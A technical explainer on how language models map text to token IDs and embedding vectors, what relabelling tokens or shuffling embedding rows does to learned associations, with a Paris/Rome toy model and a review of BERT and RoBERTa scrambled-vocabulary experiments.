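# What renaming tokens or editing embeddings does to a language model's learned associations

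## How text becomes token IDs and vectors

A large language model computes the probability that each entry in a fixed list of text pieces, called tokens, comes next in a given text. A separate and much simpler program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. The model receives only these integers, uses them to select vectors (long rows of numbers), and does arithmetic on those vectors. "Paris" therefore exists as a string of characters, as one or more integers, and as vectors, and anyone with the files can change one of these without changing the others.

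In a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, Milan Weibel called the table of vectors a kind of machine ontology and asked whether anyone had studied its implications for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Weibel gave the example of a model whose table links "AI" with "evil" and whose prompt tells it that it is an AI.

### From typed text to token IDs

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but anyone can inspect every step of how it processes text. Its tokenizer splits the fragment "One, two," into four token strings: "One", ",", " two" and ",". The space is part of the token for the word that follows it. Each string is an entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, which lists 50,257 strings and assigns each an integer called a token ID. Hugging Face's *Next token prediction with GPT* (2023) gives the IDs for this fragment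 as 3198, 11, 734, 11. Both commas get the ID 11. The model doesn't use the characters between this step and the conversion of its output back to text.

The vocabulary comes from a kind of training, though a different kind from the model's. Developers run an algorithm over a large body of text to select strings for the vocabulary, mostly by frequency. Hugging Face's *Training a new tokenizer from an old one* explains that this process is deterministic, so the same algorithm always produces the same vocabulary from the same text. The vocabulary is then stored in its own files. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* points out that these files are plain text, which makes them far easier to open and edit than the model's weights (the numbers that model training adjusts).

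The integer IDs carry no information beyond identity. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, calls the ID "merely an address", so 7193 is no closer in meaning to 7194 than to 20. IDs also don't carry over from one vocabulary to another, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens* explains that a model is locked to its tokenizer because it learned only what token 4062 means, not what the word "quick" behind that ID means.

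### From IDs to vectors and back to text

The model first looks up each token ID in the embedding table, a matrix E with one row per ID. In the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* goes through line by line, E has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. ID 734 selects row 734, which the model then uses to represent " two". *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) writes the same step as multiplying a vector by E, where the vector has a 1 in the position of the ID and zeros everywhere else. The result is identical, but the lookup takes much less computation.

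GPT-2 uses the same row of its embedding matrix for both commas. It then adds a second learned vector that depends on the position in the text, so the two commas enter the layers as different vectors.

Every number in E is learned. Training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them, along with the weights of all the layers, to make the observed next token slightly more probable. Because this process is partly random, two training runs on the same text can produce different tables. "Embedding stability" can mean, among other things, how closely such tables agree.

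The vector at each position, h₀, then passes through the model's layers. Each layer Fᵢ computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so that hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ), in the notation of *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025). The Calvin notebook collects 13 sets of hidden states from GPT-2, one for the input vectors and one for each of the 12 layers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and another part processes each position separately. A word's row in the embedding table is therefore only its starting point. In Svozil's example, "bank" near "loan" and "bank" near "river" start with the same row but end up with different hidden states. Much of what a model has learned about a word may be in the layers, so changing the word's row is not the same as changing those learned associations.

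At the far end stands the output table, a matrix U that again has one row per token ID. The model takes the last hidden state h at the last position and computes a score for every ID j, the inner product zⱼ = uⱼ · h. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Given the input "One, two,", GPT-2 assigns ID 1115 a 39.71% probability of coming next. A program outside the model chooses the next ID, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random. If it chooses 1115, the tokenizer looks up that ID in its vocabulary file and prints " three". The program then appends the ID to the input and runs the model again. The tokenizer uses the vocabulary file both to convert the input text to IDs and to convert the chosen IDs back to text. Between those two steps, the model uses its weights to compute the probabilities.

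### One word, several tokens

Most common words have several token IDs rather than one, and most rare words have none of their own.

A vocabulary can hold several entries for the same word. *SPARSEUP* (Formal, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026), a paper on text search, uses Paris as an example. Vocabulary files often mark a leading space with Ġ, and "paris", "Paris", "Ġparis" and "ĠParis" can be four separate entries. All-capital spellings, with and without the space, bring the possible total to six. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) counts these forms in cl100k, a vocabulary that OpenAI released in 2022. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 of those appear in all six forms.

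A tokenizer may split different forms of the same word differently. In cl100k, Land and Meister found 5,178 words that are a single token either with or without a preceding space, but two or more tokens in the other form. For example, " together" may be one token, while the same word without the space becomes "to" and "gether". Capitalization can also change the split. In a comparison in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 has one token each for "Running" and "running" but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING". Mistral's tokenizer splits "RUNNING" into three tokens, while Google's Gemma 2 keeps it whole, but Gemma 3 splits it. "Unbelievably" takes three tokens in Llama 3, and six in all capitals.

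A long or rare word may be split into several tokens. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows that GPT-2 has no single token for "Tokenization" and uses two, 30642 and 1634. Google DeepMind's *Tokenizer*, the documentation of the Gemma software, shows the name of the underground city Derinkuyu split into "Der", "ink" and "uyu". None of the embedding rows for those three tokens is specific to the city, so a Gemma model's layers have to assemble whatever the model has learned about Derinkuyu from the sequence. The tokenizer normally produces one split for any given string, called the canonical tokenization, although the vocabulary usually contains smaller pieces that would spell the same string.

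Each entry has its own row, which training adjusts as an input only when that exact entry occurs. The rarer form of a common word can thus get as little training as a truly rare string, as Land and Meister note. They call "The", "the" and "THE" unrelated entries, and as far as the design goes they are right. Training relates them anyway, at least for common words. When the Calvin University notebook multiplies GPT-2's row for " her" with every row in the table, the ten highest results are " her", " hers", " herself", "Her", " she", "She", "she", " HER", " Her" and " She". (Inner products also favour long vectors, so this is a rough measure of closeness.)

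Having separate tokens for the same word with and without a leading space seems to hurt performance slightly. Land and Meister trained 298-million-parameter models with vocabularies that replace the leading space with a boundary marker, so that a whole word always has the same form. In English, this reduced the error by 0.003 to 0.009 bits per byte, from about 0.885. Russian improved by a similar amount, and Korean showed no significant change. Their idea came partly from attempts to reverse-engineer the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude, so the leading-space convention is not universal.

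Renaming "Paris" means changing more than one vocabulary entry. Changing " Paris", with its leading space, leaves "Paris" at the start of a line unchanged. When Formal and colleagues merged the case and spacing variants in the output of ModernBERT, a text encoder, its vocabulary shrank from roughly 50,000 entries to 34,000.

### Tied tables

The embedding table and the output table have the same shape, and many models use one matrix for both, which is called tying. GPT-2's tables are tied. Hugging Face's configuration for the model turns tying on by default, and the Calvin notebook compares the two matrices number by number and finds them identical. Tying saves a large share of the parameters in a small model. In the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the shared matrix has 50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million, parameters, almost a third of the total, and a separate output table would add another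 38.6 million. Larger models gain less from tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 among the untied models, while Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties its tables up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion.

In a tied model, editing the embedding row for " Paris" changes both the vector the layers receive when " Paris" appears in the input and how likely the model is to output " Paris". In an untied model, the edit directly changes only the input vector.

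*Representational Capacity* (2026) compares each token's input vector with its output vector in several untied models and finds them largely orthogonal (at right angles). Two tables could look orthogonal row by row even if they held exactly the same arrangement of words, because one could be a rotated version of the other. Lopardo and colleagues accounted for this by also comparing the tables after aligning them. In the untied version of OLMo-1B, an open research model, the average cosine similarity between a token's two vectors was 0.012 before alignment (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). It rose to 0.440 after the best rotation of one table onto the other, and to 0.574 after the best linear map of any kind. The two tables therefore share a good deal of structure, but they are not copies.

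A tied model uses one table for both input and output, and training shapes that table more for output. Lopardo and colleagues compared the table of a tied OLMo-1B with the two tables of the untied version, and it matched the output table more closely (0.719) than the input table (0.525). The two models were trained on different versions of the data, which may account for some of the difference. However, the tied table was also closer to the output table in a second pair of models, and this bias weakened when the team scaled up the training signal from the input side. Editing a row in a tied model therefore changes a vector that training shaped mostly for prediction.

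### What counts as a learned association

GPT-2 gives " three" 39.71% after "One, two,". That number alone does not establish an association between " two" and " three", since " three" might be fairly probable after any list of numbers. It takes a comparison. For a context c and two tokens a and b, the natural measure is

P(b | c with a) − P(b | c without a)

or the ratio of the two probabilities where both are small. A browser demonstration from the University of Virginia does this for GPT-2: it masks one token of a sentence, runs the model again and displays which predictions the token had raised and which it had lowered. A learned association, in this sense, is a regularity from training that shows in the outputs, such as a higher probability of " France" when " Paris" stands in the text than when it does not. What goes in the gap matters. Deleting a word can leave a sentence that is odd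 for other reasons, so putting another city in its place often makes the cleaner test.

By this definition, two tokens are not associated just because their rows are close together. The rows for " AI" and " evil" might be close without the model ever making " evil" more probable after " AI", because the layers can override what the rows have in common or leave it unused. Svozil makes the general point that measuring a property from a vector shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

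### Relabelling, changing rows and renaming in the text

People speak of "renaming a token" or "editing embeddings" for operations that touch quite different parts of this machinery.

*Relabelling* changes which string belongs to which token ID and leaves all weights alone. It is harmless for the 99 unused entries that Gemma's vocabulary reserves. Google DeepMind's documentation shows that a developer can replace the placeholder string at ID 24, for example, with a custom tag. But if a developer relabels an entry that was used in training, the words a user sees no longer match the IDs the model computes with, because the weights, as NVIDIA stresses, stay fitted to the old list. The architecture implies that the same IDs still produce the same numbers, so nothing changes inside the model.

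*Changing rows* alters the embedding table instead. A row shuffle permutes the rows, so ID 734 may now select a vector that belonged to another token. A row edit changes the numbers in one or a few rows. In Columbia University's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, researchers adjusted the vector of a single new word until it captured a concept in their data, then asked Gemma about the word. When they had trained the word on incorrect answers, Gemma described responses that showed no understanding of the prompt.

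*Renaming in the text* means changing the input itself, for example by replacing every "Paris" with "Rome" or an invented name. This needs no access to any file. The tokenizer turns the new text into different IDs, possibly more of them than before.

| Operation | String-to-ID list | Embedding table | Layers | Input text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | changed | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
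| Row shuffle | unchanged | same rows, new order | unchanged | unchanged |
| Row edit | unchanged | one or a few rows changed | unchanged | unchanged |
| Renaming in the text | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changed |

When a model's input and output embedding tables are tied, shuffling or editing rows of the input table also changes the output table, unless the experimenter first makes a separate copy for the output.

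## What follows from the architecture alone when a token is renamed

Some of the effects of relabelling tokens or shuffling embedding rows can be worked out without an experiment. A standard language model uses a token ID only to select a row of the embedding table and to identify which vocabulary entry an output score belongs to. The numbering of the vocabulary is therefore arbitrary, as long as the embedding and output tables follow the same numbering.

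### The permutation result

This property is called permutation equivariance. If someone permutes the IDs and moves the rows of both tables to match, the model's probabilities move to the new IDs and otherwise stay the same. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) states this as a lemma in support of a larger claim that next-token training doesn't distinguish forward text from reversed text. The larger claim needs extra assumptions about tokenizers and positions, but the lemma doesn't depend on that claim.

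Let π be any permutation of the IDs. It might exchange 734 and 1115 and leave the rest alone. Build a second model from the first by moving row i of the embedding table E to place π(i), and row i of the output table U to place π(i) as well. Leave every other weight as it was. Then for every context of IDs c₁, …, cₙ and every possible next ID j,

p′(π(j) | π(c₁), …, π(cₙ)) = p(j | c₁, …, cₙ)

where p belongs to the first model and p′ to the second. The proof follows one text through the second model:

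1. At position t the model receives π(cₜ) and selects that row of its new embedding table. The row holds the vector that used to sit at cₜ, so the layers start from the same vectors as before, in the same order.
2. The layers work on vectors and positions and never receive an ID. They do the same arithmetic and arrive at the same last hidden state h.
3. The output row at π(j) is the old row uⱼ, so the score for π(j) is uⱼ · h, which was the old score for j.
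4. The sum in the softmax formula has the same terms in a different order, so every probability is the same too.

The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, so it doesn't change either.

Sahasrabudhe only sketches this argument, and one formula in the sketch multiplies the output table on the wrong side for the table's stated shape. For the lemma to hold, the formula should clearly permute the table's rows. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) gives the full proof for a model with attention, normalization and feed-forward layers.

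Their theorem also shows that reordering the columns of the embedding table leaves the model's function unchanged, provided the matching side of every later weight matrix is reordered the same way. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which leaves normalization out of its analysis, makes the same point about rotations. The individual numbers in a row are thus about as arbitrary as the token's ID. Two tables can differ in every entry and still belong to models that behave identically, so comparing their numbers directly is a poor test of embedding stability.

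*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the permutation to run a model on a rented server without showing the server any readable text. The customer picks a secret permutation, applies it to both tables and uploads the altered model. The customer then sends permuted IDs, receives permuted IDs and translates them back locally. On a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, the method reduced accuracy by between 0.0% and 3.5%. This isn't a clean test of the lemma, because the method also adds noise and further matrix transformations to hide the permutation. By the lemma, the permutation itself should cause no loss beyond rounding error. Several earlier methods, which disguise the input without a matching change to the weights, lost more than 30% in the same team's tests, though they also differ in other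 ways.

### Paris and Rome in a toy model

A model small enough to compute by hand shows what happens when a renaming changes only part of the model. "Paris" has ID 1 and input row (1, 0), and "Rome" has ID 2 and input row (0, 1). The possible next words are "France", with output row (2, 0), and "Italy", with output row (0, 2). The layers are identity layers, which return their input unchanged, so the last hidden state is the input row.

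When the input is "Paris", the hidden state is (1, 0), so the score for France is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 and the score for Italy is 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 for France and 0.12 for Italy. For "Rome", the probabilities are 0.12 for France and 0.88 for Italy.

We can swap the two strings in the vocabulary, so that "Rome" belongs to ID 1 and "Paris" to ID 2, swap the two input embedding rows instead, or do both.

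| What changes | ID for typed "Rome" | Vector selected | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | (0, 1) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| The two strings | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The two input rows | 2 | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Strings and input rows | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Either change alone makes typed "Rome" lead to France, and making both changes cancels the effect. The model loses nothing in any of these cases, since the vector (1, 0) still leads to France with probability 0.88. The changes only affect which typed word selects that vector.

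Elhage and colleagues call this toy model a zero-layer transformer. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another. Real transformers keep this direct route from input row to output row alongside their layers, and Elhage and colleagues found that it often seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". The proof does not depend on what the layers do, so the exchange works the same way in a large model.

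### Changing a string on the way in, on the way out, or both

The tokenizer normally uses the same vocabulary list to convert input text to IDs and output IDs back to text, but the model doesn't require this.

To see the difference, the toy has to be able to print cities as well as countries. Let all four words have the rows given above in both tables: Paris (1, 0), Rome (0, 1), France (2, 0), Italy (0, 2). After typed "France" the model now gives Paris 0.115 and Rome 0.016. (Most of the rest, 0.85, goes to "France" itself, because a long row gets a high score against itself and there are no layers to correct this.) After "Paris" it gives France 0.61. Exchange "Paris" and "Rome" again, with all weights left alone:

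| Strings exchanged | Likelier country after typed "Rome" | Likelier city after typed "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Italy | Paris |
| Only on the way in | France | Paris |
| Only on the way out | Italy | Rome |
| Both ways | France | Rome |

After the two-way exchange, a user who swaps the two names in every prompt and swaps them back in every answer gets exactly the original model's behavior. The model behaves differently on ordinary English. If a prompt mentions Rome and the Colosseum, the layers receive the vector for Paris next to the vectors for the Colosseum, a combination that was much rarer in training. The lemma guarantees the same probabilities only for text with the same substitution made throughout.

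A one-way change can also alter how the model's own earlier output is fed back to it. Suppose the program exchanges "Paris" and "Rome" only when it converts output IDs to text. The model chooses ID 1, the old ID for Paris, and the program prints "Rome". If the program appends ID 1 to the input, as in ordinary generation, the next step receives the vector for Paris, which matches the model's choice. But a chat program may store the conversation as text and convert it back to IDs at the next turn. "Rome" then becomes ID 2, and the layers receive the vector for Rome where the model had chosen Paris. This can't happen with a two-way exchange, because "Rome" converts back to ID 1.

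Similarly, swapping the input rows for Paris and Rome changes what the model predicts after either word is typed, and swapping the output rows changes which city it prints. If the input and output tables are tied, one swap has both effects. The four-word toy works as a tied model because both tables hold the same numbers. After the shared rows for Paris and Rome are swapped, typing "Rome" leads to France with probability 0.61, and typing "France" gives Rome 0.115 and Paris 0.016. If only the input rows are swapped, typing "Rome" still leads to France, but typing "France" favours Paris again.

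For the same reason, the effect of shuffling rows depends on whether the model uses the same table for input and output. In a tied model, shuffling the single table has the same effect as relabelling the strings for both input and output, and a matching change to the vocabulary undoes it completely. In an untied model, shuffling only the embedding table leaves the output table on the old numbering, so relabelling the strings for both input and output would correct the input but scramble the printed text.

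### Designs in which the ID or the string does more

The proof needs the IDs to enter through the two tables and nowhere else. Some recent designs break that condition.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, DeepSeek's module for looking up stored vectors by short sequences of tokens. Engram first merges IDs whose strings differ only in details such as capitalization, then uses the resulting numbers to compute an address in memory. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such modules in two of its blocks and maps its 129,280 token IDs to 99,092 merged ones. Permuting the two tables alone would make such a model compute the wrong addresses. The lemma still holds if one also permutes the list that assigns each ID its merged number. However, developers compute that list from the strings, so relabelling the vocabulary and then rebuilding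 the list would change the model's behaviour. Lim and Chieu (2026), in *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module*, observe that a model with a different tokenizer would have to train its Engram vectors from scratch, and they propose computing the address from the bytes of the text instead.

*MDM-Prime-v2* (2026), a model that fills in masked text rather than writing from left to right, splits each token ID into binary digits and uses the digits as input, so the numbering matters. Common tokens tend to have low IDs because tokenizer training adds frequent pieces first, and *MDM-Prime-v2* shuffles the IDs to break that pattern.

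*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) departs furthest from the standard design. The model computes each input vector from the bytes of the token string and their positions, followed by one learned matrix, instead of looking up a learned row. The vectors for "compute" and "commute" therefore start out close together. If someone exchanges the strings "Paris" and "Rome" and the program recomputes the vectors, typed "Rome" gets the ID that used to belong to "Paris" but still produces the vector for the letters R-o-m-e, so the exchange doesn't change the model's input. The output table still has one learned row per ID, though, so the model would print "Rome" where it used to print "Paris". Shravan has released models of this type with up to 120 billion parameters.

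The condition holds for the standard design, which is still the most common. The lemma concerns equivariance, since it describes a model whose tables someone has rearranged to fit the new numbering. An invariant model, which would give the same results under any renaming without rearrangement, would need a different kind of training, such as the one in *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023), which uses new random vectors for every text.

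### Limits that come from the tokenizer and the text

In the toy, a word is one string with one ID. Actual vocabularies are messier.

Most large models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer first splits the text into basic symbols, then applies an ordered list of merge rules, each joining two neighbouring pieces into a longer one (*AdaptBPE*, 2026). A string can be in the vocabulary even though the tokenizer never produces it. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "information" into "inform" and "ation". Adding "infor" and "mation" to its vocabulary does not change how it splits that word, because the older rules have already put the boundary after "inform".

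In *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE*, Didenko (2026) gives the example of the Ukrainian string "країн". A Ukrainian tokenizer builds it by joining "краї" and "н". The tokenizers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and NVIDIA's Nemotron join "ї" and "н" first, which leaves "кра" and "їн". Copying the Ukrainian rule into these tokenizers has no effect, because the two pieces it joins are never adjacent.

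Purason and colleagues test whether a tokenizer can produce a vocabulary entry by giving it the entry's own string. If the result isn't that single entry, the merge rules can't produce the entry from any text. When they extended four vocabularies in the common way, by adding strings from a separately trained tokenizer, between 3.6% and 10.5% of the added entries failed the test on average across 70 languages. The share rose with the number of entries added.

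Exchanging " Paris" and " Rome" requires no new merge rules, because the existing rules already build both strings. If " Paris" is instead renamed to an invented word, the tokenizer will split that word into smaller pieces when a user types it, unless someone adds suitable merge rules. Without them, the old ID for " Paris" will never reach the model from typed text. The renaming still works for output, since printing needs no merge rules, and the program will print the invented word whenever the model outputs that ID. Removing the rule that built " Paris" can also make longer entries that depend on it unreachable, and Didenko had to check for this after every removal.

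Some tokenizers can bypass the merge rules with a setting called `ignore_merges`. The tokenizer first checks whether a whole chunk of text matches a vocabulary entry and, if it does, uses that entry directly. Llama 3 relies on this setting for certain tokens, and *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) also enables it. These tokenizers would encode the invented word as a single token, provided that the earlier step that cuts text into chunks doesn't split it.

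Other vocabulary entries also still spell the old word, with or without a leading space or with different capitalization. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) exchanges tokens that have a leading space only with each other, and does the same for tokens without one, to preserve the spacing. If someone exchanges only the forms with a leading space, the model associates " Rome" in mid-sentence with France but still associates "Rome" at the start of a line with Italy. Shravan looked at the rows nearest to a test word's row in six released models, from 135 million to 671 billion parameters, and mostly found other spellings of the same word. A renamed entry therefore stays close to entries that still spell the old word.

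Renaming causes a different problem for text about the word itself, because the spelling of a city's name, unlike the country it is in, depends on what the city is called. If "Paris" and "Rome" are swapped both ways and the prompt is "Rome begins with the letter", the layers receive the vector for Paris. A model that has learned how Paris begins will then favour P, which is wrong. This is consistent with the lemma, which guarantees that "Rome begins with the letter P" is now exactly as probable as "Paris begins with the letter P" was before. The same problem affects rhymes, alphabetical order, letter counts and derived words like "Parisian".

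### What the proof can and cannot settle

The proof shows that a standard model does not use a token's string in its computation. Replacing every string in the vocabulary with nonsense would not change the probabilities the model produces from the same IDs. The strings mattered earlier, when they determined which ID each stretch of training text became, and whatever the model learned from that text is in the weights.

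The symmetry extends to training, at least in an idealized case. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that, for a simplified transformer, relabelling the tokens relabels the gradient of the loss in the same way, so training in infinitely small steps preserves the symmetry throughout. In that case, the number assigned to a word before training is arbitrary.

The equation holds when both tables and the IDs move together. It doesn't predict how much damage moving only one table does to a trained model, and it doesn't cover partial edits. In the toy with two countries, the logarithm of the ratio of France's probability to Italy's is 2(e₁ − e₂) for an input row (e₁, e₂), so moving the row for Paris halfway towards Rome, to (0.5, 0.5), makes the two countries equally probable. The toy uses identity layers, but real layers might use the surrounding words to correct a displaced vector,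 or they might turn a small displacement into a large error. Further training might refit the moved rows or adjust the layers to them. The architecture permits all of these outcomes, and only experiments on trained models can show which of them happens.

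## Experiments that shuffle or replace the whole embedding table

If someone shuffles the rows of a trained model's embedding table and changes nothing else, the layers receive some other word's vector for every word in the text. Most researchers who have tried this then trained the model further and measured how much of its earlier ability returned. The recovery may be what researchers call transfer, where the layers are still useful once the model adapts to the new pairing of words and vectors, or it may be relearning, where the extra training teaches the task again from scratch.

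Researchers usually replace tokens in the text instead of shuffling the embedding table. The layers receive the same vectors either way, as long as each token always has the same replacement.

### Scrambled words in BERT

In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) used BERT, a text encoder that Google had trained to fill in missing words in English. Developers fine-tune such a model for a task by adding a small classifier on top and continuing training on labelled examples. The team fine-tuned one copy of BERT on ordinary English and another on English with each word replaced by a fixed substitute from the same dataset. They tested the second copy on text with the same substitutions.

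In the main version, each word's substitute had a similar frequency in the dataset and the same number of BERT tokens as the original. In one dataset, "a" changed places with the full stop and "is" with "the", so that "a lady wearing a batman shirt" became ". car , . peach playing". A second version paired words at random.

Four of the tasks require one label for the whole input. The label indicates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), or whether a film review is positive, negative or neutral (SST-3). The other two tasks require a label for every word. In one, the label is the word's part of speech, and in the other it indicates whether the word belongs to the name of a person, place or organization.

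| Task | BERT, English | BERT, similar-frequency substitutes | BERT, random substitutes | LSTM, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-3 | .71 | .65 | .64 | .62 |
| SNLI | .91 | .84 | .82 | .78 |
| QNLI | .91 | .82 | .79 | .68 |
| MRPC | .86 | .82 | .78 | .72 |
| Parts of speech | .97 | .86 | .81 | .85 |
| Names | .95 | .74 | .72 | .75 |

The last column shows results for an LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of network, which started from pretrained GloVe word vectors. On all four whole-input tasks, BERT did better on scrambled text than the LSTM did on ordinary English. On the two word-labelling tasks, BERT's scores fell much further, to roughly the LSTM's level.

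Choosing substitutes with frequencies similar to the original words' improved scores by 1 to 4 points on the whole-input tasks. A word's frequency tends to affect its vector, so a substitute of similar frequency has a vector somewhat like the original's. BERT kept most of its performance even without frequency matching.

The substitutions might also have preserved meaning by accident, for example by swapping "good" and "great". To check, the team used a simple classifier that only looks at which words occur. They trained it on ordinary English and ran it on scrambled text without retraining. Its scores fell sharply, so the substitutes did not generally point to the same answers as the original words.

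### Transfer or relearning

A high score on scrambled text doesn't by itself establish transfer, because a network could learn a good deal about "car" from SNLI's 550,000 training examples alone. Wu, Liu and Potts therefore trained copies of BERT from random weights, with different numbers of layers, and compared them with pretrained copies of the same depth. The random copies had plenty of time to learn, with up to 500 passes through the data and up to 5,000 on the small MRPC dataset.

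On the whole-input tasks, the pretrained copies did better at every depth, and their advantage grew with the number of layers. On the word-labelling tasks, the two kinds of model scored about the same. So BERT's pretraining helped with scrambled SNLI but hardly at all with scrambled names, where the .74 comes mostly from relearning.

The LSTM, by contrast, did not benefit from GloVe vectors when they were assigned to the wrong words. On scrambled text, it scored .57 on SST-3 with GloVe vectors and .58 with random ones, and the differences on the other five tasks were at most .01. Whatever BERT transferred must therefore have come mainly from its layers, or from how its layers and vectors fit together, though BERT is also a much larger network than the LSTM.

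The team also froze BERT's weights and trained only the classifier on top. On three tasks the scores dropped significantly compared with full fine-tuning. For SST-3, the classifier worked best when attached to the second layer, which suggests that the later layers made the displaced vectors less useful. Freezing usually lowers BERT's accuracy somewhat on ordinary English too, so not all of the loss comes from the scrambling. Still, either the layers or the vectors had to change before the pretrained model was much use, and neither this experiment nor the ones with random weights can show which. Finding out would require a run that trains only the embedding table and keeps the layers frozen.

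In the workshop version of the paper, Wu, Liu and Potts (2022) add that current benchmarks may overestimate how well models understand language. Their results only partly support this, because a fixed substitution hides the meaning of words but removes no information. Anyone with the list of pairs could restore the original text. A model that scores .84 on scrambled SNLI may be using shallow patterns, or it may have learned from the training examples what many of the substitutes stand for.

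### Shuffled and reinitialized rows in RoBERTa

Wu, Papadimitriou and Tamkin (2022), in *Oolong*, used a similar method and got a much more pessimistic result. They wanted to know what makes it hard to move an English model to a new language, where vocabulary, grammar and spelling all change at once. So they changed English in one respect at a time and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on altered versions of GLUE, a collection of nine language tests.

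Three of the changes concern the embedding table:

- In the token swap, every token gets a fixed partner, which amounts to a row shuffle.
- In the word swap, the partners are whole words, and the tokenizer splits the new words afterwards. If "cat" becomes "audible" and "bravery" becomes "visible", the shared piece "ible" no longer has a consistent meaning.
- In the reinitialization, the team replaced the table's rows with new random ones.

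The team reports that reinitialization reduced the average GLUE score by 40% and the token swap reduced it by 21%. They conclude that about half of the damage from a random table comes from missing information about particular tokens, and the other half from vectors unlike those the layers were trained on. A shuffled table still contains vectors of the right general kind. The word swap did no more harm than the token swap, so keeping word pieces consistent seems to matter little once the words are scrambled.

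To help each altered model recover, the team then continued RoBERTa's original training, filling in missing words, on about 15 million tokens of altered Wikipedia text before fine-tuning. Both the shuffled and the reinitialized models ended up 18% below the original, so keeping real vectors in the wrong places no longer gave an advantage.

The token-swapped model recovered much less on some tests than on others. On MNLI, which is like SNLI but draws on many kinds of text, it scored .72, against .88 for the unaltered model. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, it scored .05, against .59, where 0 is no better than chance. Changing word order did far less harm. With the words of every sentence in random order and no continued training, RoBERTa scored .82 on MNLI, and its average score fell by 13%. With French word order and some continued training, it scored within a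 few percent of the original.

In the published version, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2023) conclude that models cannot recover from a misaligned vocabulary even after those 15 million tokens of continued training. That is about 0.45% of the text that Google used to train BERT. RoBERTa's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 entries, so each would occur 300 times on average, and most would occur far less often because a few words make up most of any text. The experiment shows that recovery is slow, but not that a shuffled model would never recover with more data.

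### A labelling problem in the *Oolong* results

The detailed score table in *Oolong* contradicts the paper's text. In the columns labelled token swap and word swap, the average score before continued training is about 40% below the original, the same as for reinitialization. If these labels are correct, shuffling is no better than starting from random embedding rows.

The column labels are almost certainly in the wrong places. The table also has columns for four foreign tokenizers, taken from BERT, ALBERT (another English model), a French model and a Dutch model. Each required a reinitialized embedding table, and the text reports virtually no difference among them. Yet the columns labelled French and Dutch are only 21% and 20% below the original, while the other two are about 40% below it. If the columns labelled French and Dutch actually hold the token swap and word swap results, and the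 five low columns hold the results for the reinitialized models, the table matches everything in the text.

The two studies share two tests, and the earlier BERT results on them support this reading. The table below shows BERT's scores with random substitutes alongside both possible sets of RoBERTa's scores after shuffling.

| Test | BERT, random substitutes | RoBERTa, columns labelled as swaps | RoBERTa, columns labelled as French and Dutch |
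|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | .79 (from .91) | .60 and .54 (from .93) | .79 and .79 |
| MRPC | .78 (from .86) | .68 and .68 (from .88) | .76 and .77 |

The mix-up doesn't affect the scores after continued training, when all seven columns are between .69 and .73 on MNLI and between .00 and .06 on CoLA.

### Why the two studies seem to clash

With the labels corrected, the two studies' results differ much less than their conclusions suggest. Their results on QNLI and MRPC were nearly the same, but one team emphasized how much performance BERT kept and the other how much RoBERTa lost. The remaining differences are on different tests. BERT fell only from .91 to .82 on SNLI with random substitutes, while RoBERTa fell from .88 to about .67 on MNLI and to zero on CoLA.

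The BERT results don't support the amount of fine-tuning data as the main cause of the differences between datasets, even though more examples give the model more chances to relearn each word. Random substitution lowered the score by 8 points on MRPC, which has 3,700 training examples, and by 9 points on SNLI, which has 550,000. It lowered the score by 23 points on the dataset with names, which has 12,500 examples, more than three times as many as MRPC.

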